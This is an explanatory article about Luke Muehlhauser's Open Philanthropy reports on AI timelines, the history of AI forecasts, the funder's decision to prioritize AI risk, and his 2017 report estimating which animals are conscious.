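# Luke Muehlhauser's Open Philanthropy reports on AI forecasting and moral patienthood

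## The author, the funder and the first study of AI timelines, 2015

Between 2015 and 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a series of reports on forecasting and moral patienthood. The forecasting reports covered when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might arrive, how well people had predicted it before, and whether anyone can predict events ten or more years ahead. The others covered moral patienthood, the question of which beings deserve moral concern. Open Philanthropy wanted answers to help it decide what to fund, and made the reports public on its website.

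Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. All of Muehlhauser's reports predate the name change.

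Open Philanthropy's staff believed that a philanthropist's most important choice is which causes to fund, and they compared causes on importance, neglectedness and tractability. To judge importance, Open Philanthropy asks, "How many individuals does this issue affect, and how deeply?" A cause is neglected if few other donors are active in it, and money tends to go further in such causes. A cause is tractable if a funder can see clear ways to make progress. Open Philanthropy used this comparison to choose its first focus areas in 2015 and 2016, when Muehlhauser was new to the organization.

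The importance question is hard to answer for advanced AI and for farm animals. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) argued for Open Philanthropy that AI might change civilization as much as farming and industry did, which would place it among the most important causes. How urgently to treat it depended on whether the change might come within a couple of decades, so the funder needed a view on timing.

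The word "individuals" is a problem when assessing grants for farm animals, because a grant for chickens or fish scores well only if chickens and fish count. In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, Muehlhauser (2017) therefore reworded the criterion to ask how many "moral patients" an issue affects, meaning beings whose interests count morally for their own sake. How much the interests of one kind of moral patient count against those of another is a separate question, called moral weight.

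### The author and his way of working

From 2011, Muehlhauser was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make very advanced AI safe. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2015) announced that he would move to a research position at GiveWell on June 1 of that year, citing a passion for research, and promised to keep supporting MIRI with money and advice. His ties to MIRI are relevant to his first study of AI timelines, which came out four months later. The study relies on a small circle of forecasters that included MIRI, and some of its data came from a collection of predictions that MIRI had put together.

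As an analyst, and later a senior analyst, Muehlhauser researched whatever questions Open Philanthropy needed answered, on subjects including treatments for insomnia and the history of philanthropy. He then moved from research to leading its grantmaking on AI governance. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, he describes AI governance as the norms, laws, politics and institutions that will affect how AI turns out for society. He also sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic until May 2024, when he stepped down to focus on Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*.

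Muehlhauser's role narrowed in July 2026, when Caleb Watney, co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, joined the funder and took over its work on US AI policy. Muehlhauser had helped recruit Watney for the role, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). He renamed his own team AI Governance & International Policy, and his staff page, Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*, now lists him as managing director for that area.

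The research reports are unusual in that a generalist with limited time reads widely in a field outside his training, stops long before he has read all the literature, and tells readers what he now believes and how strongly. Muehlhauser set out the norms for this in a December 2017 guide to what Open Philanthropy calls "reasoning transparency", which is meant to help readers tell how much to change their minds in response to a document. He advises writers to open with a summary that links to the details, to show which considerations matter most, and to state how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it. The kinds of support he lists range from the writer's own detailed analysis to a source the writer can no longer remember but trusted at the time. Several of his examples point out weaknesses in his own work. He faults his report on carbohydrates and obesity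 for not making clear that randomized trials had influenced its conclusion most. In the insomnia report, he had guessed that a better measure of sleep would cost $2 million to $20 million to develop, while warning that the figures came from vague memories of conversations.

Where he can, Muehlhauser turns a loose claim into one that someone could check. In his insomnia report, he describes his list of about 70 systematic reviews as fairly complete, then specifies in a footnote that he is 70% confident he missed fewer than five reviews of a certain kind and date. Such numbers are most useful when their author is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims he makes with 70% confidence turn out to be true. Muehlhauser doesn't ask readers to assume he is well calibrated, and offers the numbers to make clear what he is claiming. A skeptic could check his claim about the insomnia reviews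 by counting them, but the study of AI timelines ends with a forecast about the next hundred years, which can't be checked that way.

### What to forecast

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach some stated level of capability. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (October 2015), Muehlhauser set out to forecast what machines will be able to do rather than how they will do it, because the benefits and risks depend mostly on what they can do. He also thought capabilities were easier to foresee over long periods, because economic incentives push toward a capability more strongly than toward any one technical route. For example, it is probably easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in 20 years than which computing architecture will provide it.

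Muehlhauser chose high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as his milestone. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had used the term in a 2014 survey for AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Because "most" and "typical" are imprecise, Muehlhauser suggested a stricter definition. An HLMI would be a machine that could do 95% of the occupations in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list at least as well as the median-skilled person paid to do each job. It could have up to six months of training and cost up to 10,000 times as much as the human.

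That last allowance is generous, and a machine that barely qualified under it would put hardly anyone out of work. Muehlhauser argued that the right settings depend on what one is worried about. Someone interested in jobs might ask when machines will replace median workers in 70% of occupations, at the same cost as a human and after a year's training. Someone worried about losing control of AI would ask when a machine could, at any price, match the 90th-percentile worker in each of a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation.

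Machines do not improve evenly across jobs, so by the time one reaches human level at the last occupation on the list and meets the definition, it will probably be far beyond human level at many of the others. AI might therefore seem to observers to rush past the milestone. A bigger problem for the study is that few of the forecasters whose predictions Muehlhauser had collected defined their target this carefully, so they may have been predicting quite different things.

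HLMI is not the milestone that Open Philanthropy went on to use in setting its priorities. In May 2016 Karnofsky introduced "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. By the more detailed version of the definition, AI would qualify in any of three ways:

- It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
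- It could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in the world in 2016, or more than half of total wages.
- It could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

An HLMI would probably count as transformative, but so would a system that transformed a few sciences and could do little else. Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that people tended to underestimate the scale Open Philanthropy had in mind. He blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. To show the scale, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war.

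### Surveys and trends

Muehlhauser did no literature search for the 2015 study. He had followed the small field of HLMI forecasting since 2011 and felt he knew where the best work was, much of it by Katja Grace and Paul Christiano at the research project AI Impacts. The lack of a search limits the study, but he states it plainly enough for readers to allow for it.

Muehlhauser began with surveys of experts and rejected most of them. In most, the respondents were not mainly AI scientists, were enthusiasts for HLMI, or were included for an arbitrary reason, such as having attended a particular conference. Only one survey had none of these faults. In it, Müller and Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited living AI scientists to assume that science would continue without major disruption and to name the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing.

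| Chance that HLMI exists | Median answer | Mean answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

The gap between the median and the mean, nearly a century in the last row, comes from a minority who gave very late dates. Those who declined to answer might have held different views, so Müller and Bostrom pressed a random 17 of them to respond. Two did, and both gave dates earlier than the mean and the median. Their answers are weak evidence against the suspicion that only optimists had taken part.

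Grace had plotted surveys and individual predictions together and found that they clustered around 2040 to 2050. She dismissed several common complaints about AI forecasts, including that people always put AI 20 years away. Muehlhauser thought a weaker form of that complaint had some merit. People with no idea when a technology will arrive may choose a date 10 to 50 years away, because anything sooner seems to require a visible path and anything later sounds overconfident. Judging Grace's chart by eye, he noticed that the median forecast had moved about a year later with each passing year, as one would expect if people were choosing a comfortable number of years ahead. He also shared Grace's concern that optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field and that predictions of short timelines are more likely to be published.

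Even so, he gave the surveys some weight, because experts could have agreed that HLMI was at least a century away but did not. He wanted someone to repeat the Müller and Bostrom survey every three to five years, with a better response rate and perhaps 300 scientists.

The most thorough review of past technology forecasts that Muehlhauser knew of, by Mullins in 2012, suggested that projecting a measured trend usually beats asking experts. But the right trend for AI was hard to find. The usual method is to estimate how much computation the human brain performs and then work out when a computer of that power will become affordable, and it gave widely varying results. On assumptions associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, computing power equal to a brain's was already available in 2015 for about $3 an hour. Assumptions from a workshop on emulating the brain in software put the date when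 AI could compete with a person earning $100 an hour between 2027 and 2055. Other estimates ranged from about 2019 to 2087.

After revising this part in April 2016, Muehlhauser wrote that he and his colleagues were inclined to place "very little weight" on the approach. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude. Better algorithms can also make up for weak hardware, and vice versa, so a hardware trend alone omits a major factor. Most of the AI scientists he had talked to expected software to be the bottleneck, and every adjustment for software he had seen added to a hardware trend looked like a guess. If the $3 figure was right, it supports his view, because HLMI had not been developed even though sufficient hardware was already available.

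Muehlhauser warned against taking comfort in the fact that the hardware projections and the expert surveys gave similar dates. Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil had been publicizing hardware projections for years, and many of the experts had probably absorbed them before they were surveyed.

### Ten to 120 years

A third method gives only a lower limit on the time until HLMI. A forecaster lists what current systems lack, such as long-term memory or planning at several levels, and guesses the shortest time in which researchers could supply it all. Muehlhauser admitted that he had seen nobody do this with much more than gut feeling, but it was part of his reason for predicting "confidently" that HLMI would not exist within ten years. He was right, as no machine could do 95% of human occupations by October 2025.

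He was less sure what might upset the longer forecasts. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, might end, or safety concerns might hold developers back. In 2013 he had also listed a tipping point in the incentives to develop AI, and by 2015 he thought it might already be under way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had argued that AI was now good enough to sell, so small improvements were worth large sums and attracted more investment, which paid for further improvements.

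Muehlhauser wrote in the study that hardly any forecasters had explained their reasoning in enough detail for a critic to identify the number in dispute. In conversation, he could sometimes find what looked like the source of a disagreement, such as how to project progress in a field that had received little money for most of its history. Sometimes he changed the other person's mind on that point, but their overall estimate rarely changed. He concluded that people's arguments might have had little influence on the dates they forecast, and that the same might be true of his own.

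Muehlhauser concluded that we know "very little" about HLMI timelines. Surveys and hardware trends weakly suggested that HLMI would come during the 21st century. His own 70% confidence interval was "something like 10–120 years", or roughly 2025 to 2135. He called even this unstable, explaining that if he forgot the figure and someone asked him again, he might well say 15 to 90. The interval is also slightly hard to reconcile with his confident prediction about the first ten years. If he had split the remaining 30% evenly between the two ends, HLMI would have had a 15% chance of arriving by 2025. Either he used "confidently" for a prediction with a 15% chance of being wrong, or he thought a wait of more than 120 years was considerably more likely than one of less than ten.

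## The 2016 review of past AI forecasts and the decision to prioritize AI

While Open Philanthropy was considering whether to make AI a priority, its staff sometimes met an argument from history. AI researchers had over-hyped their field before, so today's forecasts were probably too optimistic as well. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tested this argument against the historical evidence. He read or skimmed several histories of AI and tracked down the original sources of many famous predictions so that he could read them in context. He also tried to work out what he would have believed himself had he been forecasting in the 1950s and 1960s. He called the work incomplete and non-systematic, and reported five impressions:

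- Hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, though people often exaggerate how extreme the best-known predictions were.
- After about 1973, few experts discussed HLMI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures.
- A second wave of hype in the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.
- About 70% of the individual forecasts in the standard collection come from just three groups of people.
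- The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial early case against the optimists. Muehlhauser guessed that it would have persuaded him at the time, but he wasn't confident of this.

If the first three are right, the field badly over-promised HLMI only once, and one episode is little reason to discount every forecast made since.

### The famous predictions

Some early AI researchers really did make very optimistic forecasts. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He also expected that "in a visible future" machines would handle the full range of problems that people can. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. The histories suggested two reasons for this confidence. Some researchers thought that whatever made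 a program great at chess would also make it intelligent in general, and many expected to find out within a few years how people think.

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the most explicit dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. He thought such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "explosion" of progress. In 1962 he predicted that this would happen in 1978 and cost $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any human in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. His estimate of the remaining wait had grown from 16 years to 24 in eight years, as people who complain of over-hype would expect.

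Some of the other famous quotations are less clear. In his best-known forecast, from 1960, Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found that Simon went on to say people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser concluded that Simon might not have had HLMI in mind.

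That defense of Simon is weak. People can keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are able to do all of them, because using the machines elsewhere may still be more profitable. Simon separately predicted what machines would be able to do "technologically" and which jobs people would hold "economically". Although his economic forecast was moderate, his technological forecast, read literally, describes something very like HLMI by 1980.

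Muehlhauser is more convincing about a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal, and called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Bert Raphael, an AI researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the Stanford robot Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

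Minsky later recalled that his view in those years had been much vaguer. He had thought an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to 400 years, an estimate he credited to his colleague John McCarthy. Muehlhauser could find no record of either man saying anything like this before 1977, so he left open what Minsky had expected in 1970. Minsky's 1967 forecast was optimistic in any case.

The best source on the views of less famous researchers is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. Nearly three-quarters therefore expected to wait more than 20 years, and the largest group turned out to be right. The survey came late in the period of hype, when some respondents may already have lowered their expectations,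 and nobody seems to have asked them how confident they were. Even so, it is a reason to doubt that Simon and Minsky spoke for the whole field.

### The boom of the 1980s

Historians disagree about when the first "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, began. Some date it to about 1973, when the US defense research agency DARPA cut its AI funding and a critical report led the British government to end support at all but two universities. Others date it to 1966, when a US committee found that machine translation was making little progress and the government stopped funding it. The AI scientist Nils Nilsson counted 1975 to 1985 as boom years. But all the histories Muehlhauser read seemed to agree that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had begun to realize how hard HLMI would be.

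Companies then became excited about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. The first commercial success, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Muehlhauser thought the evidence was mixed on whether this excitement extended to HLMI, but was inclined to think it did not. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but was mostly about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. At a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom, researchers introduced the term "AI winter" and senior scientists urged colleagues not to promise too much.

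He also pointed out that the standard collection of forecasts contains only three individual predictions of HLMI from between 1971 and 1992. Two came from Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three projected growth in computing power without relying on expert systems. This is his weakest evidence, and the warnings from researchers at the time are better. The count depends on how hard the collectors looked, and he found several forecasts in his own reading that they had missed.

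### Sixty-five forecasts

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the collection's history. Two contractors, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, gathered 95 predictions for MIRI, the institute Muehlhauser had led before joining Open Philanthropy. AI Impacts later cut the number to 65 by removing duplicates, survey averages, statements that weren't about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years.

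Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had analyzed the original 95 forecasts and found that the experts contradicted one another considerably. They could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed. The most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years away. These findings are probably the best statistical support for the argument from over-hype, although AI Impacts did not check whether they held after its changes.

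Muehlhauser objected that the forecasts came from too narrow a set of people. He counted 5 by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. He labeled the rest "other" and put their number at 29, which would make 75 in all. The correct number is almost certainly 19, which fits both the total of 65 and his statement that the three named groups make up about 70%. The older copy of Muehlhauser's page has the same error.

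Kruel interviewed a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. But most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, and one of the 1990s futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had co-founded MIRI. Muehlhauser warned that these connections might have heavily biased the sample. Collectors from other circles, such as the machine learning community, might have found quite different forecasts.

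With that caution, AI Impacts' own analysis somewhat supports the view that the early years were unusual. All six forecasts made before 1980 predicted a shorter wait than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be about 1 in 64. Forecasts from before and after 2000 otherwise looked much alike. AI Impacts found almost no relationship between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait, which counts against the suspicion that people predict AI within their own lifetimes.

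It also found that people who volunteered predictions in public tended to give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. This gap is a reason to discount public forecasts today, regardless of what happened in the 1960s.

### Would a careful analyst have been fooled?

Even one bad episode should worry a funder that would have been misled by it, so Muehlhauser looked for critics he could have read at the time. In 1961, the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser found this unpersuasive because Taube never explained why the theorem would rule out intelligence in machines but not in brains. He gave up on Taube's book after four chapters.

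*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the report that Dreyfus wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1965, surprised Muehlhauser. He came away thinking that its criticisms of the methods of the day were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He had not expected much from a philosopher who had written a dissertation on Heidegger, and had suspected that some histories were correct to portray Dreyfus as a badly informed critic whom AI researchers were right to ignore. Much of Muehlhauser's answer depends on his judgment of the report, but he did not have time to explain his reasons, so readers who want to check that judgment have to read Dreyfus.

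Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had also been cautious. In a 1961 discussion, he suggested that tasks such as recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple function of its own. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, took part in the same discussion. He was no expert on computers, but McCarthy and Minsky could not persuade him. When Minsky offered bets on what an existing IBM computer might eventually do, Pierce asked whether he would live to see them settled.

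Muehlhauser concluded that he might well have believed the optimists if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. He thought he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce if he had spent more than 40 hours and seriously tried to make a forecast, as an analyst for a funder like DARPA might have. This would have been more likely after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus.

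Muehlhauser admitted that he could never know what it was like to read Dreyfus's report without knowing how the next 50 years turned out. In the 1960s, he might have skipped it, or assumed it contained some technical mistake because the experts were unimpressed. An analyst then also had less reason to distrust experts, since much of the research on their poor forecasting came later.

Hindsight also affects whom we choose to listen to. Shannon's 1963 article was hopeful as well as cautious. He expected "remarkable advances" within 10 or 20 years from programs that search for solutions by rules of thumb, and a reader who did not know the outcome could have found this encouraging. The 40-hour figure is a guess about a situation nobody can recreate, and it deserves much less weight than what Muehlhauser found in the original sources.

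### Karnofsky's decision

Muehlhauser first published the review at the start of May 2016. On May 6, in the post that introduced transformative AI, Karnofsky used it to answer people who cited past "false alarms". He accepted that researchers had overestimated the pace of progress in at least one period. He also saw a substantial chance that Open Philanthropy would have believed them, a more pessimistic view than Muehlhauser's 40-hour guess. But he saw little evidence that researchers had been similarly overoptimistic since the 1970s. He would discount their claims somewhat because people tend to be overenthusiastic about their own field, but he thought the history gave little reason to discount them further.

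The post also relies on Muehlhauser's 2015 study for its choice of the most useful expert survey, and for the view that affordable computers might already match the processing power of a brain. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, and said that neither surveys nor trends were his main reasons. He was highly confident that even the most thorough investigation would yield a chance of at least 1%.

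Much of the support for these numbers came from long discussions with three young AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were listing the most important unsolved problems in AI. Karnofsky was struck that the list was not clearly very long, and that nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. He acknowledged that the three were friends of his and not a representative sample, and that outsiders could not check the conversations. Muehlhauser's review helped him answer an objection to the 10% figure but was not its source.

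Karnofsky announced the decision in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which made these risks a major priority for 2016. He was committing senior staff time more than money, because few grants were ready to make, and he promised a formal review in about a year. The 20-year forecast mattered because philanthropy often takes a long time to produce results. If the forecast chance had been negligible, he would still have made AI a focus area, but with a lower priority.

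Before committing, the staff had sought out critics. They asked 35 AI researchers to talk, spoke to 25, and met fewer strong skeptics than expected, though a few prominent people who might have been highly skeptical declined. Karnofsky still worried about an "echo chamber" in which his closest advisors and the effective altruism community might have been reinforcing what he already believed.

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky recalled publishing a long critique of MIRI in 2012. Because so few experts endorsed MIRI's concerns, he had assumed that experts had strong counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and began to suspect that most of their colleagues had simply not thought about those concerns.

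The biggest change came with *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it won considerable praise, the computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed with one of its central concerns, and Karnofsky found none of the criticisms compelling. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that there were no strong counterarguments. He also mentioned progress in deep learning, his growing respect for the effective altruism community, and improvements at MIRI.

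Karnofsky did not list Muehlhauser's review among the causes, and most of these changes happened before it came out. The 2015 study of timelines is a more plausible influence. Karnofsky wrote that during 2015 he changed his mind significantly about how soon to expect transformative AI, but he did not say why.

### Over-hype since 2016

Later forecasts can show whether researchers were still too optimistic. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 experts when AI would reach a range of milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that by 2023 only one milestone had fallen outside the experts' 90% confidence intervals: AI had still not beaten people at the video game Angry Birds. The essay's author would have been in awe of this record, but a second survey in 2022 raised doubts about it.

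AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* reports more mixed results. AI had progressed faster than the experts predicted at writing text and code, and more slowly at playing games and in robotics. The experts showed no general tendency to overestimate progress. The author took the results as slight evidence that experts can tell which areas of AI will move fastest.

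More recently, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow, although critics had accused him at the time of believing company hype.

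Legg, one of the forecasters in the collection of 65, kept to the same date for years. TIME reports that in 2011 he gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He told the magazine that he had first made this prediction more than two decades before they spoke, so by 2011 he had already kept to it for years. Good, by contrast, moved his date 16 years later in the eight years after 1962. Legg was also more optimistic than the median respondent to Kruel, who had asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics and other work. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* gives the median answers as 2025, 2035 and 2070.

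## The 2017 report on consciousness and moral patienthood

To help Open Philanthropy judge grants for farm animals, Muehlhauser asked more generally which beings are moral patients. His candidates included chimpanzees, lobsters, Venus flytraps, companies, ecosystems and self-driving cars.

The report, published in June 2017, is about 140,000 words long. Answering readers' questions on the Effective Altruism Forum on June 28, Muehlhauser estimated that it had taken him more than 800 hours and said it was by far his largest project. He warned that its length came from breadth rather than depth. When he researched insomnia, he knew which studies to read, but scholars of consciousness disagree even about what kinds of evidence are relevant, so he sampled many fields.

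Muehlhauser studied only one criterion for moral patienthood, phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A being has it if there is something it is like to be that being. He explained the concept with examples instead of a theoretical definition. As a teenager he sometimes twisted an ankle playing basketball and felt no pain until the play ended five seconds later. The pain was a conscious experience, but his nerves' processing of the injury during those five seconds probably was not, and he doubted that it mattered morally. If a fish's whole response to injury is like that, he wasn't sure he would care about it.

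Philosophers have proposed other criteria for moral patienthood, such as rational agency or membership of the human species. Muehlhauser started with consciousness because it seemed the most widely accepted criterion and because he was most confident that he cared about it. He suspected consciousness might not be enough, since a being whose experiences were never pleasant or unpleasant might not matter to him at all.

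He also made four assumptions about consciousness:

- **Physicalism:** physical processes fully explain it.
- **Functionalism:** anything that processes information in the right way is conscious, whatever it is made of.
- **Illusionism:** some features that consciousness seems to have, such as qualities no mechanism could account for, are illusions, and science should explain why they seem real.
- **Fuzzy boundaries:** no sharp line separates conscious beings from the rest, or conscious processes from unconscious ones within a single mind.

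Muehlhauser held all four assumptions before he began and came away more convinced of them, which he admitted could be confirmation bias. In a 2009 survey, 56.5% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward physicalism, but illusionism seems to be uncommon. He thought the first three assumptions made little difference to which animals he would judge conscious. The fourth makes it awkward to ask which animals are conscious. He quoted the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who compared asking whether all mammals are probably conscious to asking whether any birds are wise.

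### Looking for a test

One way to find out which animals are conscious is to apply a theory of consciousness, but Muehlhauser found none that explained enough. His example was the philosopher Michael Tye's theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious if it carries information with three properties. The information must be ready to affect beliefs and desires, concern general features rather than particular objects, and be finer-grained than our concepts, as when we can tell apart two shades of red but have no separate concept for each.

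Tye uses the theory to explain blindsight. Some people with brain damage say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess correctly whether an X or an O is there. In Tye's view, the information guides their guesses but isn't available for forming beliefs, so they have no experience of seeing. Muehlhauser wanted to know what "belief" means if it excludes these guesses but includes other weakly held impressions. He also wanted a theory to predict in some detail what people report about their experiences. As it stood, he thought Tye's theory might make some webcams conscious, though he expected Tye to disagree.

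Without a theory, one can argue by analogy, listing features that might indicate consciousness and checking which animals have them. Muehlhauser made a table of about 40 such features, including wound guarding, play, tool use and recognizing oneself in a mirror, but left most of the cells blank for lack of time. A deeper problem with the method is that nobody understands consciousness well enough to tell which similarities are relevant. He illustrated this with an argument from the philosopher Gary Varner: turkeys and cattle are both warm-blooded animals that people eat, and turkeys hatch from eggs, so cattle probably do too. We know this is a bad argument because we understand reproduction well enough to see that the similarities are irrelevant.

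Humans also do many of the listed things unconsciously. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient who, during a seizure, picked up a cup, drank from it and walked to the door without apparent awareness. The human gut has about 400 million neurons, more than a chicken's whole brain, but few people think the gut is conscious. A slime mold, which has no neurons, can solve mazes. Muehlhauser's favorite counterexamples were programs, such as one that plays a Mario game by searching through possible paths. It avoids pits, chooses routes and seems to distinguish the enemies it can safely jump on from the others, but he saw no reason to think it felt anything.

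A firm requirement for consciousness would be more useful than a list of hints, because it would rule some animals out. Muehlhauser examined whether the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, is such a requirement. Brain imaging and injuries suggest that conscious processing in humans depends on parts of it. But the neuroscientist Björn Merker described children with hydranencephaly, whose cerebral hemispheres are almost entirely missing. They smile, laugh, cry and prefer particular toys and tunes. In a later survey of 108 caregivers, 94% thought their child could feel pain.

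These children do not prove that humans can be conscious without a cortex, because they can't describe any experiences they have, small pieces of cortex usually remain, and other brain regions may have taken over functions that the cortex normally performs. Even if humans do need a cortex, birds and fish might not, because the relevant functions might have moved into the cortex only when mammals evolved. Muehlhauser judged the case for requiring a cortex to be weak, or at least equivocal. He did not investigate other proposed requirements, such as language, so he had not ruled out that one of them excludes fish.

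### Rare or widespread?

Muehlhauser had no test for consciousness to rely on, and he found that his views depended heavily on broader considerations. The strongest reason for consciousness to seem rare was the idea that any intelligent behavior could in principle occur without it. For example, a machine could look up its responses in a table that lists every possible input to a person's senses, along with the person's response. It would behave exactly like the person, and even write articles about consciousness, but he thought it would not be conscious.

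Such a table would not fit in the observable universe. Muehlhauser's more practical argument drew on programming, where very different internal steps can produce the same output. If consciousness depends on particular steps, other steps might produce the same behavior without it. He did not know whether any system of reasonable size could imitate a human in this way. He also thought it more reasonable than not to assume that mammals are conscious, because their brains are so similar to ours.

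How many animals are conscious depends largely on how complicated consciousness is. If it needs only the sort of information Tye describes, many animals probably have it. Other theories also require a brain to represent its own mental states, which fewer animals may be able to do. Muehlhauser leaned toward the more demanding theories because so much human processing seems to be unconscious. But some of that processing may be conscious in a way that the person cannot detect by introspection. Looking into this possibility in January 2017 raised his estimates a little.

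Research on animal behavior supports the same conclusion, because scientists keep finding sophisticated abilities in more species. Muehlhauser distrusted many of the studies, but even Clive Wynne, a notably skeptical psychologist, accepted that pigeons can tell Monet's school of painting from Picasso's. Muehlhauser expected the trend to hold even if 60% of the findings Wynne accepted failed to replicate.

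People see human feelings in almost anything, including moving geometric shapes. Dennett described a rabbit trained to fear something while a patch covers one eye. When the patch is moved to the other eye, the rabbit is no longer afraid. Muehlhauser concluded that a rabbit's experience, if it has any, probably differs from a human's in more ways than lacking complicated reasoning.

### The probabilities

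Muehlhauser's intuition came first. He guessed a probability for each kind of animal, then asked himself what had influenced the guesses, and found four factors: how long ago its ancestors split from ours, how much its brain resembles ours, how sophisticated its behavior seems, and how many neurons it has. Thinking about the factors then shifted his guesses a bit. Muehlhauser gave these figures, several of the neuron counts being rough guesses:

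| Being | Last ancestor shared with humans (million years ago) | Neurons | Probability of consciousness as defined by example | Probability of consciousness "of a sort I intuitively morally care about" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 86 billion | >99% | >99% |
| Chimpanzees | 6.7 | 28 billion | 85% | 90% |
| Cows | 96.5 | 10 billion | 75% | 80% |
| Chickens | 311.9 | 221 million | 70% | 80% |
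| Rainbow trout | 453.3 | 12 million | 60% | 70% |
| Common fruit flies | 796.6 | 120,000 | 10% | 25% |
| Gazami crabs | 796.6 | 100,000 | 7% | 20% |
| AlphaGo | – | – | <5% | <5% |

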